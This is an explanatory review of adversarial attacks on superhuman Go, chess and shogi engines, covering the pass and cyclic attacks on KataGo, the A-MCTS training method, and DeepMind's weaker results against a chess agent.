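# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go, chess and shogi engines: does the method carry over between games?

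## How Go, chess and shogi engines work, and what exploiting one means

An adversarial attack on a game engine (a program that plays a board game) tries to beat it using only legal moves, by steering it into positions it misjudges. The attacker need not play well in general. In 2022 and 2023, a group of researchers trained Go programs that reliably beat KataGo, an engine far stronger than any human, even though human amateurs could beat those programs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, and they called for tests in other games. Chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, are the obvious candidates because their engines have also surpassed the best humans, and some learned by nearly the same method as KataGo.

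### The three games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures an enemy group and takes it off the board by filling the last empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the computer ruleset KataGo trained on, each player gets a point for every stone of their own and for every empty intersection in a region that only their stones border. A single stray enemy stone inside a region cancels the points for its empty intersections. Human players would normally agree that such a stone is dead and remove it before counting, but Tromp-Taylor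 has no such step.

Chess players win by checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can stop. Captured pieces leave the game for good, so the board empties as play goes on, and many games between strong players end in a draw.

Shogi is played on a 9-by-9 board and also ends in checkmate, but a captured piece changes sides. Its new owner keeps it in hand and may later drop it on almost any empty square instead of making an ordinary move. Captures therefore don't reduce the number of pieces available for attack, and a single move can start an attack in a quiet position. Games are long. In the final of the 2024 World Computer Shogi Championship, they averaged 178 moves, counting each side's moves separately (Takizawa, 2024, *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*).

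### Two families of engine

A strong engine in any of these games searches through possible continuations and evaluates the positions where the search stops. The shogi programmers Shiba and Noda, in *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and front line of shogi AI"), compare the search to a human's reading ahead and the evaluation to a feel for the whole board. They sort shogi engines into two families, and chess engines divide the same way.

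The older family uses alpha-beta search, which Shiba and Noda illustrate with a small tree. The side to move has two candidate moves. After the first, the opponent has three replies, which lead to positions worth 7, 3 and 5 to the side to move. The opponent will choose the 3, so the first move is worth 3. The engine then turns to the second move and finds a reply that leads to a position worth only 2. It can stop searching the second move there, because the opponent can already hold that move to 2 or less, whatever the remaining replies are worth. This gives the same result as searching the full tree with much less work, and the engine can use the time saved to look further ahead.

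Such an engine evaluates a huge number of positions, so each evaluation must be fast. Until 2018 most strong shogi programs used a linear formula, which was fast but could not represent how one feature of a position changes the value of another. Nasu (2018), in *高速に差分計算可能なニューラルネットワーク型将棋評価関数* (roughly, "A neural-network shogi evaluation function that allows fast incremental calculation"), proposed NNUE, a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor about as fast as the linear formula. Much of its speed comes from the form of its input. In the version that Shiba and Noda describe, the input has one entry for each combination of a king's square with the type and location of one other piece. That makes 81 × 1,548 = 125,388 entries, nearly all of them zero. An ordinary move changes only a few entries, so the program adjusts its previous sums instead of recalculating them from scratch,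 as a larger network would.

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, then adopted the design, NNUE, in 2020. Shogi engines have also borrowed from chess. YaneuraOu uses an adaptation of Stockfish's search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *YaneuraOu*. When YaneuraOu won the world championship in 2019, 16 other entrants in a field of 56 listed it as a library, including the programs in second and third place. A weakness in that shared search code could affect many shogi engines at once, but a weakness in the evaluation might not, because YaneuraOu accepts evaluations from other developers.

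KataGo belongs to the second family, along with Leela Chess Zero in chess and dlshogi in shogi. These engines use a much larger neural network with two outputs, usually run on a graphics processor (GPU). The policy network gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. In KataGo and dlshogi, these are two branches of a single network. The eng​ines search with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree one position at a time. Each pass starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree, preferring those that the policy network rates highly, that have turned out well so far, or that have seldom been tried. When the pass reaches a new position, the engine runs the network there and uses the value estimate to update the positions along the path. Each pass is called a visit. The number of visits per move measures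 how much the engine searches, and the engine normally plays the move with the most visits.

According to Shiba and Noda, alpha-beta shogi engines search faster than deep-network engines but judge the positions where the search stops less accurately. Alpha-beta engines have a reputation for strong endgames, and deep-network engines for strong openings. Alpha-beta search never produced a top Go engine, so an attack on a leading Go engine is always an attack on a deep network with MCTS. In chess and shogi, an attacker can target either kind of engine.

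The deep networks learn mostly by self-play. KataGo plays games against itself, using MCTS to choose the moves. Training then adjusts the policy network to predict the moves the search favoured and the value network to predict the result of each game. Better networks improve the search, which then produces better training games. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 GPU days by the time of the attack. The procedure comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi separately in the same way.

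NNUE networks can also learn from self-play, using positions labelled with the engine's own evaluation and the game's result. Shiba and Noda describe a newer method in which the developer replaces those evaluations with a deep network's estimates before training. The two families of engines are therefore less separate than their search methods suggest, and a deep network's misjudgements could in principle pass to a small network trained to copy its estimates.

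### The leading engines in 2025 and 2026

Of the three games, chess has the clearest leading engine, Stockfish. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship that ran from January to April 2026, it beat a relative newcomer, Reckless, by 59 to 41 and won its twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela Chess Zero had been runner-up in each of the six previous seasons. It lost the last of those finals, in 2025, by 57.5 to 42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. Leela, the best MCTS engine in chess, is thus somewhat weaker than Stockfish, the best alpha-beta engine.

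Several engines have won the world computer shogi championship in recent years. Takizawa lists dlshogi as champion in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 an NNUE program named "Hey, you wanna be a CSA member?" won, and dlshogi came second. Hisui, a first-time entrant by the engineer Yuhei Omori, won the May 2026 championship on a tiebreak after tying with Ryfamate, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players*. Third place went to dlshogi, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026), which gives the winner's name as Hyocho. Championship results are at best a rough guide to an engine's strength, because each finalist plays only seven games in the final and the organisers don't limit hardware, so a faster machine may contribute to a win.

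The evidence for Go is older. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go engine when Wang and colleagues attacked it. They argue that it is superhuman by comparing it with an earlier engine, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU days of training, a small fraction of the training it has had since.

### What counts as an exploit

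Call the engine under attack the victim, and suppose that it is fixed, so that it learns nothing from one game to the next. Score a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Of all possible opponents, the one with the highest expected score against this victim is the best response to it. The victim's exploitability is the best response's expected score minus the value of the game, meaning the score that perfect play on both sides would produce:

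$$\text{exploitability}(V) = \max_{A}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{score of } A \text{ against } V] \;-\; v$$

Nobody knows *v* for a player who always has the same colour, and in shogi it may be far from ½. The Asahi Shimbun reported that the first player scored 83.9 percent in the final league of the 2026 championship. That league had only 28 games, and over the five championships up to 2024 the first player won about 58 percent of the games that had a winner. Still, an adversary that always moved first could score well without exploiting its opponent. Alternating colours solves this problem, because whatever perfect play gives the first player it takes from the second. Averaged over both colours, *v* is exactly ½, so exploitability lies between 0 and ½.

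A best response can be calculated exactly only for games much smaller than Go, chess and shogi. Shiba and Noda estimate the size of a complete search by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of the average game length, which gives about 10^120 positions for chess, 10^220 for shogi and 10^360 for Go. A best response is somewhat easier to find than perfect play, because the victim's replies are fixed and only the adversary's own moves branch. That roughly halves the exponents, but 10^60 positions in chess is still far too many to search, especially since every reply requires a full run of the victim.

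Researchers can train an adversary and measure how it scores against the victim. The best response must do at least as well, so the result is a lower bound on exploitability. An adversary that takes 90 points from 100 games with alternating colours shows that exploitability is at least about 0.4, give or take sampling error. A failed attack shows much less, because researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the victim is robust or the attacker searched badly.

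Suppose an engine always plays the same move in the same position, and for each colour at least one sequence of legal moves beats it. An opponent who had memorised those two sequences would win every game, so the engine's exploitability would be ½, the maximum, however strong it was against everyone else. Many superb engines may be close to that maximum. Wang and colleagues assume that any victim has weaknesses, since optimal play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. They wanted to know how hard those weaknesses are to find, so they tracked the adversary's win rate and the computation it used in training and during play.

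Tracking computation also rules out a trivial way to beat KataGo, which is to make a stronger player by training a copy of it for longer or letting the copy search deeper. Similarly, Reckless's 23 wins against Stockfish in their 2026 match don't suggest an exploit, because Reckless is also among the best engines in the world. In Wang and colleagues' view, even a new training method that produced a better engine than KataGo with a fraction of the computation would not clearly count as an attack. They also limited the adversary to placing stones or passing. An attacker who could rearrange the board or dictate the victim's moves would have easier ways to win.

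Instead, they looked for non-transitivity, a loop of results like the one in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the engine, the engine beats human players, and those humans beat the adversary. General strength cannot explain such a loop, because a player strong enough to beat the engine on merit would also beat the humans. The adversary must be winning through something specific to the engine. This test can miss cases, because a strong human who learns the trick also exploits the engine but does not lose to amateurs, so there is no loop.

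KataGo was far above human level, yet it lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat. There were reasons to expect no such loop among very strong players. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues had also argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises, so that near the top the better player wins.

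How far that result extends beyond Go is unclear. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, and if it is, their success suggests that many other systems are vulnerable too. But they also allowed that Go engines may be unusually vulnerable, in which case the result is much weaker evidence about other games. They noted that their attack could in principle run on any AlphaZero-type training system, which would make it usable against Leela Chess Zero and probably dlshogi. It suits Stockfish and the YaneuraOu engines less well, because it predicts the victim's replies by consulting the victim's policy network and these engines have none. An attacker would have to run the engine itself for every predicted reply or train a separate network to imitate it.

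## How a trained adversary beats superhuman Go engines

The attack on KataGo grew out of an artificial board position that Michael Dennis, a member of the research team, built to confuse the engine. Wang and colleagues give an example of such a position. Black has several separate groups and can win by following a rule simple enough for a beginner, which is to connect two groups as soon as White plays between them. Yet when KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40 percent of the games. Such a position reveals a weakness but doesn't give an opponent a way to win, because KataGo might never let it arise in a real game. An adversary has to steer the game into a position that KataGo misjudges, while KataGo chooses its own replies.

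### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary learns much as KataGo did, by playing games with MCTS and training its network on them. But it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself, which Wang and colleagues call victim-play. It also learns only from positions where it is to move, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Anyone who can run a copy of the engine has roughly the same access.

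The search had to change too. In ordinary MCTS, one policy network supplies the likely moves for both players. That makes sense in self-play, but an adversary that searched this way would prepare for an opponent like itself. In adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS, each player's moves come from that player's own network. When a visit reaches a position *x* where the adversary is to move, it follows the move that leads to the position *c* with the highest value of

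$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \cdot \pi(c \mid x) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here V̄(*c*) is the average of the value estimates collected from *c* onwards, π(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the adversary's policy network assigns to the move, *S* is the number of positions explored below a given point, and the constant α sets how much the search explores. This is the ordinary MCTS rule, but when the victim is to move, the search picks a move at random, using the probabilities from the victim's policy network.

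This version is called A-MCTS-S (S for "sample"). Its averages and counts leave out positions where the victim is to move, unless the game ends there. This is presumably because the adversary's network never trains on such positions, so its estimates for them would be unreliable.

A-MCTS-S models a victim almost exactly when the victim plays straight from its policy network, without search, but it underestimates a victim that searches. A-MCTS-R ("recursive") corrects this by running the victim's own search every time the victim is to move in the adversary's tree, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would need about 2.5 million network evaluations to choose one move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their adversaries with A-MCTS-S and used A-MCTS-R only to test how much a better prediction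 of the victim would help.

The adversary's network started from random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have broken the limit on access, and the copy might just have become a stronger ordinary player. But a random network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it can learn almost nothing from the results alone. KataGo's training system partly solved this by also training the network to predict things like which player will own each point at the end of the game, which it can learn even from games it loses.

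The rest of the remedy was a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developer publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved throughout its training. In the longer of the two main training runs, the adversary first faced checkpoint 39, an early network no larger than its own. Whenever it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. The eleventh checkpoint it faced was the strongest KataGo network at the time, which Wang and colleagues call Latest. They then kept Latest as the opponent, increased its search from one visit per move to 2, 4, 8 and eventually 131,072, and raised the win rate needed to advance to 75 percent. The adversary's network stayed small throughout, and evaluating a position with it takes about a fiftieth of the arithmetic that Latest needs.

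### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9 percent) against Latest playing without search. In that setting, Latest is roughly as strong as a weak professional. Training the adversary took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 GPU, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo spread over the rest of the board, puts a few stones inside KataGo's area and passes. KataGo passes in reply, and the game ends with the adversary ahead. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the stray stones prevent the empty points around them from counting for KataGo, while the adversary's corner counts in full. KataGo's version of these rules removes some dead stones before counting, but only those that could not survive under any circumstances. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave,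 McLean and colleagues, 2023) explains that the stray stones stay on the board because they could still live if KataGo did not defend.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6 percent, almost exactly its true win rate, so a neural network can learn to evaluate these endings. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network failed to learn this because games like these are so different from the ones KataGo plays against itself.

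Some Go players dismissed the first draft of the paper because the attack seemed to rely on quirks of one ruleset, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Under human scoring, KataGo would have won such a game by a huge margin.

The researchers replied that KataGo lost under rules it had trained on. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and the researchers had switched off the optional settings that make it pass when a human would. Tromp-Taylor was the most common ruleset in its training, although KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated its share at no more than about 20 percent. Gleave and colleagues add that KataGo has no built-in model of how people play, so its safety under human scoring is largely luck. They suspect the flaw lasted for years because it never made KataGo lose to a human.

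The researchers have the better case on fairness, since KataGo had every chance to learn the rules under which it lost. Still, the sceptics had a point that the attack shows little about how well KataGo plays Go. It exploits a mistake about when to stop playing, and a small amount of search removes that mistake. When KataGo used eight visits, the adversary won 15 percent of its games with A-MCTS-S and 88 percent with A-MCTS-R, but at 32 visits neither version worked. The attack also didn't require much skill. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White against Latest playing without search, and it beat one earlier checkpoint every time.

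Wang and colleagues patched KataGo with a simple rule that forbade it to pass while it had any legal move outside its completely safe territory, meaning territory that would survive even if KataGo never answered another move there. The pass adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched engine. The patched engine was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it when both used 2,048 visits.

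The patch created a new weakness. In a situation called seki, each side would lose stones by moving first, so both should leave the area alone. An engine that isn't allowed to pass can run out of other moves and have to play there. In one example, the patched KataGo turns an 8.5-point win into a 25.5-point loss. The researchers trained another adversary, this time starting from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint. It learned to set up seki positions and consistently beat the patched engine, but lost to the unpatched one.

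### The cyclic attack

The same method, starting from random weights and training against the patched engine, produced an adversary that wins in a completely different way. It gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group, surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. The researchers had not known that Go engines misjudge such rings. As far as they could tell, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

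A Go expert on the team reviewed sample games from throughout the adversary's training. After about 220 million training steps, it was already beating Latest without search, mostly by attacking groups that were not rings. It let KataGo build one enormous group with very few liberties (the empty points next to a group) and surrounded it with single stones that KataGo could have captured at any moment. KataGo failed to detect that the group was about to run out of liberties, and lost it. From about 270 million steps on, the adversary mostly attacked rings, and the strongest version came at 545 million.

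| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins against patched KataGo | Adversary's wins against original KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. An adversary that scores 97.3 percent against it, averaged over both colours, would put its exploitability at 0.47 or more, out of a maximum of 0.5. The adversary's win rate at 10 million visits is less precise because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 83 percent. Few people could use that much search as a defence, since it takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

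Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, far more than the first and about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. It played less than 2 percent as many games as KataGo had, but the later games took a lot of computation because the victim searched so much on each move. The adversary gained most of its strength earlier in training. After using 7.6 percent as much computation as KataGo, it already won 94 percent of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits.

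The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches, and more visits did not improve its results, so it does not win by looking further ahead. The attack needs room, and the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it tends to win or lose by a large margin. In the sample games on the project's web page *Cyclic attack*, it wins by 47.5 to 167.5 points and loses by 127.5 to 282.5.

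One game that Wang and colleagues analysed shows how the trap develops. KataGo plays Black, with the patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary plays poor moves from the start, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90 percent. A strong human would also like Black's position. At move 20 the adversary begins a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stays near the edges, and KataGo takes control of the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can seem safe to ignore a few moves there.

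At move 74 the adversary starts to use its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves it builds a loose outer wall in the top left, while KataGo's stones link up around the small group until they form a ring. The ring is now caught between two sets of enemy stones, but KataGo can still save it with a straightforward move and would then win by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might find that move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and once the adversary plays move 189 the ring cannot escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover.

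KataGo's win estimates typically stay above 99 percent for most of the game and then collapse, often just one move before the capture. In some games they swing wildly before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change much more slowly.

The team's expert examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, it had built a ring or come within one stone of doing so. In six, KataGo broke through the wall, mostly with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game. In the other four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or a move later but didn't. In some of those four, its search had assumed that KataGo would not defend, because it modeled KataGo as playing without search. A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, found the right move in those cases. It also helped in five games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at a million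 visits after reaching a winning position. Simulating ten of the victim's visits corrected two of the five mistakes, and simulating 100,000 corrected all five.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The ring shape itself causes the error, and this part of the explanation rests on direct tests. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by a stone or two, so that the ring is complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affects the score, the safety of any group or the best next move, but many KataGo checkpoints evaluate the two positions very differently.

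The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Each layer of Latest has 256 channels, and each channel has one number for every point on the 19-by-19 board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board depending on whether the ring was complete. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels differed less when the ring was safe anyway, and did not stand out when both positions in a pair contained a broken ring.

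The same channels also changed after KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. That makes them good candidates for where the misjudgement appears, but it may start earlier, since in other measurements the retrained network differed from the old one from around layer 16, and more clearly from layer 21. This evidence is only correlational. Showing that the channels cause the error would require altering them and checking whether the evaluation improves, which Wang and colleagues leave for later work.

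Wu hypothesizes that KataGo's network overcounts the liberties of groups that form a ring. The network is mostly convolutional, so each layer computes its value for a point from the values at nearby points, and information crosses a large group in small steps over many layers. If the network keeps a running total of a group's liberties in this way, each liberty enters the total once when the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network can then count the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might register as having ten or fifteen, and so look far too safe to need defending.

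This would explain why the network overestimates the group's safety, and why a single stone that breaks the ring can correct the error. But a hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network basic liberty counts, so the simplest version of this explanation can't be quite right. Any double counting presumably affects something harder to calculate, such as how many moves the opponent would need to capture the group. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network also loses to cyclic attacks, so convolution is not the whole cause.

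In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He put more weight on the training data. Large rings are very rare, so the network applies rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. Under one such rule, an eye is false, and gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, such eyes can be real. That rule alone would make a ring look weaker than it is, while the attack depends on the ring looking stronger, so the rule is better read as an example of how local rules fail on rings than as an explanation of the attack. Training on more ring positions has corrected most of the errors Wu knew of, but according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, a newly trained cyclic adversary still won 65 percent of its games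 against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Other engines and human players

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other Go engines at superhuman settings. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Gleave and colleagues point out that the best human players would struggle to win even 1 percent. The adversary is otherwise much weaker than those players. It played more than 2,300 games on the public KGS Go server and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's grade. Tony Wang, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in the two games listed on the project page *Human games*.

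A person can use the attack much more flexibly than the adversary can. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then played without any computer help. He would set up a small group, let the engine surround it, then surround the resulting ring and make its capture certain before the engine reacted. Meanwhile, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring but was too far behind elsewhere. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

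Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 three, five and finally nine handicap stones, extra stones placed on the board before play begins, and won each time. In the nine-stone game, his outer wall had many gaps at move 141, and the bot could easily have saved its group. The bot resigned at move 227.

An amateur who knew the trick could give a top bot a head start, whereas Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, needed one to compete with KataGo by ordinary means. In July 2026 he received two stones, which Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued at about 17 points. It reported that he lost the first game heavily and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the match 2–1, according to Kang (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move.

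Other players have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Fine Art, and the Go teacher Nick Sibicky demonstrated it on YouTube in 2023. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the top engines by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. According to ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people learned this from weak AIs built to fight strong ones. That sounds like the cyclic attack, though he doesn't name it. He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick in 2017, but nobody has tested this. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go engines are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

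Leela Zero could share the blind spot even though the adversary rarely beat it. The blind spot only matters once a ring exists, and the adversary probably struggled to get that far. For a hundred moves or more before the ring forms, it is losing badly and depends on the victim's moves. The victim usually has several moves that are almost equally good, and some of them would ruin the trap by accident. Over about a million training games, the adversary could learn which ones KataGo tends to choose. Against Leela Zero, its search still expected KataGo's replies, and Leela Zero often played something else. Pelrine could adjust to what the engine played, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. The comparison is rough, since the adversary faced Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits.

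Tests on different versions of KataGo support this explanation. As the pass adversary specialised in beating Latest, its win rate against an older and weaker checkpoint fell to around 22 percent. Similarly, about 220 million steps into its training, the cyclic adversary was learning to beat Latest but doing worse against checkpoint 39. The team's expert thought that the early checkpoint was no better than Latest at recognising the danger, but that it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

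A low score by an adversary trained against a different engine is therefore poor evidence that an engine is safe. The same would apply to chess engines. Finding out how vulnerable Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are would require training an adversary against each of them, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

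## What happened when a similar attack was run on chess

*Approximate exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that DeepMind researchers trained against a chess program before anyone attacked KataGo. The adversary learned to exploit an early version of the program but none of the later ones, while the same method succeeded in Go. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two games, but it is poor evidence that strong chess programs are robust or harder to exploit than Go programs, because the chess program was so weak that an ordinary strong engine would have beaten it easily.

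### How the adversary learned

The DeepMind team wanted to estimate exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation. Poker researchers already had a rough method, local best response (LBR), which searches a little way ahead and evaluates the outcome with a hand-written formula. The method is only as good as the formula, and it isn't obvious what formula would work well outside poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network and the short search with a form of MCTS. They call the resulting player an approximate best response, and the algorithm that trains it ISMCTS-BR.

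The "IS" stands for "information set", meaning all the situations that a player can't tell apart because some cards are hidden. In poker, the algorithm works out how likely each hidden hand is, given how the opponent plays, and searches from hands drawn with those probabilities. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so there the algorithm is ordinary MCTS, except that it takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's own policy. A-MCTS-S, the search used against KataGo, uses essentially the same idea, and Wang and colleagues describe the two projects as concurrent.

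According to a revised version of the paper, which appeared at the AI conference IJCAI (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022), each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 positions each, far fewer steps than AlphaZero's own training took.

The team checked the method in games small enough to calculate the best possible result exactly. Against near-optimal players in small card games and simplified versions of the board game Scotland Yard, the adversary reached between 94.9 and 99.9 percent of that result. In a small poker game, a player who always folds and a much more sophisticated player had almost the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the sophisticated player was harder for the adversary to exploit.

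### One early success in chess

The team trained its own AlphaZero-style agents as victims. In chess, the adversary exploited the checkpoint saved after 50,000 training steps but failed against the 100,000-step checkpoint and every later one the team tried. In Go, the attack succeeded at every search setting.

The Go adversary won by exploiting how the game ends and is scored. A commenter on Gleave and colleagues' post thought this sounded very much like the pass attack on KataGo. One of the post's authors was fairly confident that it at least wasn't the cyclic attack, because the final board printed in an early version of the DeepMind paper didn't look like the result of capturing a large ring. He also wished the paper included full game records, which would have shown which attack it was.

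If the Go attack was a pass attack, it isn't a fair comparison with chess. Chess players can't pass and don't count territory, so a chess adversary must checkmate the victim. Training the cyclic adversary against a version of KataGo patched against the passing mistake took more than a hundred times as much computation as training the pass adversary. A chess attack is more like the cyclic attack, because neither can exploit that mistake. Success in Go and failure in chess could therefore reflect a loophole in Go scoring, even if the chess network evaluates positions no more reliably than the Go network does.

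### Why the chess failure is weak evidence

The fully trained chess agent could beat Stockfish at skill level 5 but no higher. Stockfish's skill setting runs from 0 to 20, and every level below 20 deliberately weakens the engine. However, an appendix to the preprint rates the agent at roughly level 0. The preprint also gives two lengths for the chess training, 400,000 steps in the main text and 550,000 in an appendix. At either skill level, the agent was far below the best human players and even further below the leading engines.

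Full-strength Stockfish would surely win nearly every game against such an agent, so the agent's exploitability must have been close to the maximum of ½, but the adversary failed to find a way to exploit it.

Beating a mediocre program with sound chess would not be an exploit in the sense used for KataGo, because it would show no loop of results. It would show that the adversary could learn to win at chess, but there is direct evidence that it struggled to do so. Even against an opponent that chose its moves at random, the adversary drew about 10 percent of its games. The 2022 version reports that it got 90 percent of the possible reward against a random player, which is consistent with that draw rate when a win counts 1 and a draw 0. In Go and Connect Four, the adversaries got 100 percent.

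A random player soon gives away most of its pieces, so the adversary presumably had overwhelming positions in those drawn games and failed to win them. It might have drawn by repeating moves or by stalemate, where the opponent has no legal move but its king is not in check. Human beginners make the same mistakes, and an adversary at that level had little chance against an opponent that could defend itself.

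Timbers and colleagues blamed a lack of signal, meaning that the adversary won too few games to learn from. Like the KataGo adversary, this one started from random weights, so any competent opponent would beat it at first. Its value network learned from game results. If these are all losses, the network learns to predict a loss in every position, and the search has no basis for preferring one move to another. The policy network learns to imitate the search, so it doesn't improve either. Self-play avoids this problem because both sides start out equally bad, and every game that isn't drawn provides both a win and a loss to learn from.

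This would explain the cut-off between 50,000 and 100,000 steps even if the chess agent's robustness did not change. The early checkpoint presumably blundered often enough for a beginner to win occasionally, and those wins got the learning started, but later checkpoints blundered less.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), like *Approximate exploitability*, reports that early versions of a program were easier to exploit. The program, Solly, plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, one learning agent played against two fixed copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round against copies trained for only 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 units against more experienced versions. A player who won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The paper takes the decline to mean that Solly became harder to exploit as it learned. That is reasonable, especially since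 the learning agents still made a profit against the later versions and so had wins to learn from. It is harder to say whether Solly had fewer weaknesses or whether its weaknesses were just harder to find.

A learned attack can also succeed while missing most of a program's weakness. Timbers and colleagues ran their neural-network attack, ISMCTS-BR, against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet used as a unit of stakes). The simpler LBR method had won between 0.52 and 0.76 when it was free to bet in every round. But when its designers allowed it only to check or call in the first two rounds, it won 4.02, about three times as much as ISMCTS-BR. The comparison is inexact because ISMCTS-BR played a reconstruction of Slumbot and LBR played the original. Still, an attack that used some knowledge of poker exposed far more of the weakness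 than a general method did. Nobody tried a comparable attack, using knowledge of chess, on the chess agent.

### What a curriculum changed in Go

The 2022 version has no results against AlphaZero-style agents in chess. It reports attacks on two such agents in Go, both using 800 visits per move. One agent's value network learned to predict the final result of the game, as in AlphaZero, while the other's learned to match the agent's own estimates 25 moves later. The agent trained on its own estimates was stronger, winning about 77 percent of the games between the two. But the adversary beat it in about 40 percent of their games, compared with about 20 percent against the agent trained on final results.

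Neither of those scores proves that the victim was exploitable. Perfect play would score ½ on average over both colours, so an adversary that scores 0.4 sets no useful lower bound on exploitability. Such a player's frequent wins against a strong Go program are striking, but if the researchers had stopped there, the attack would not have proved exploitability in Go either.

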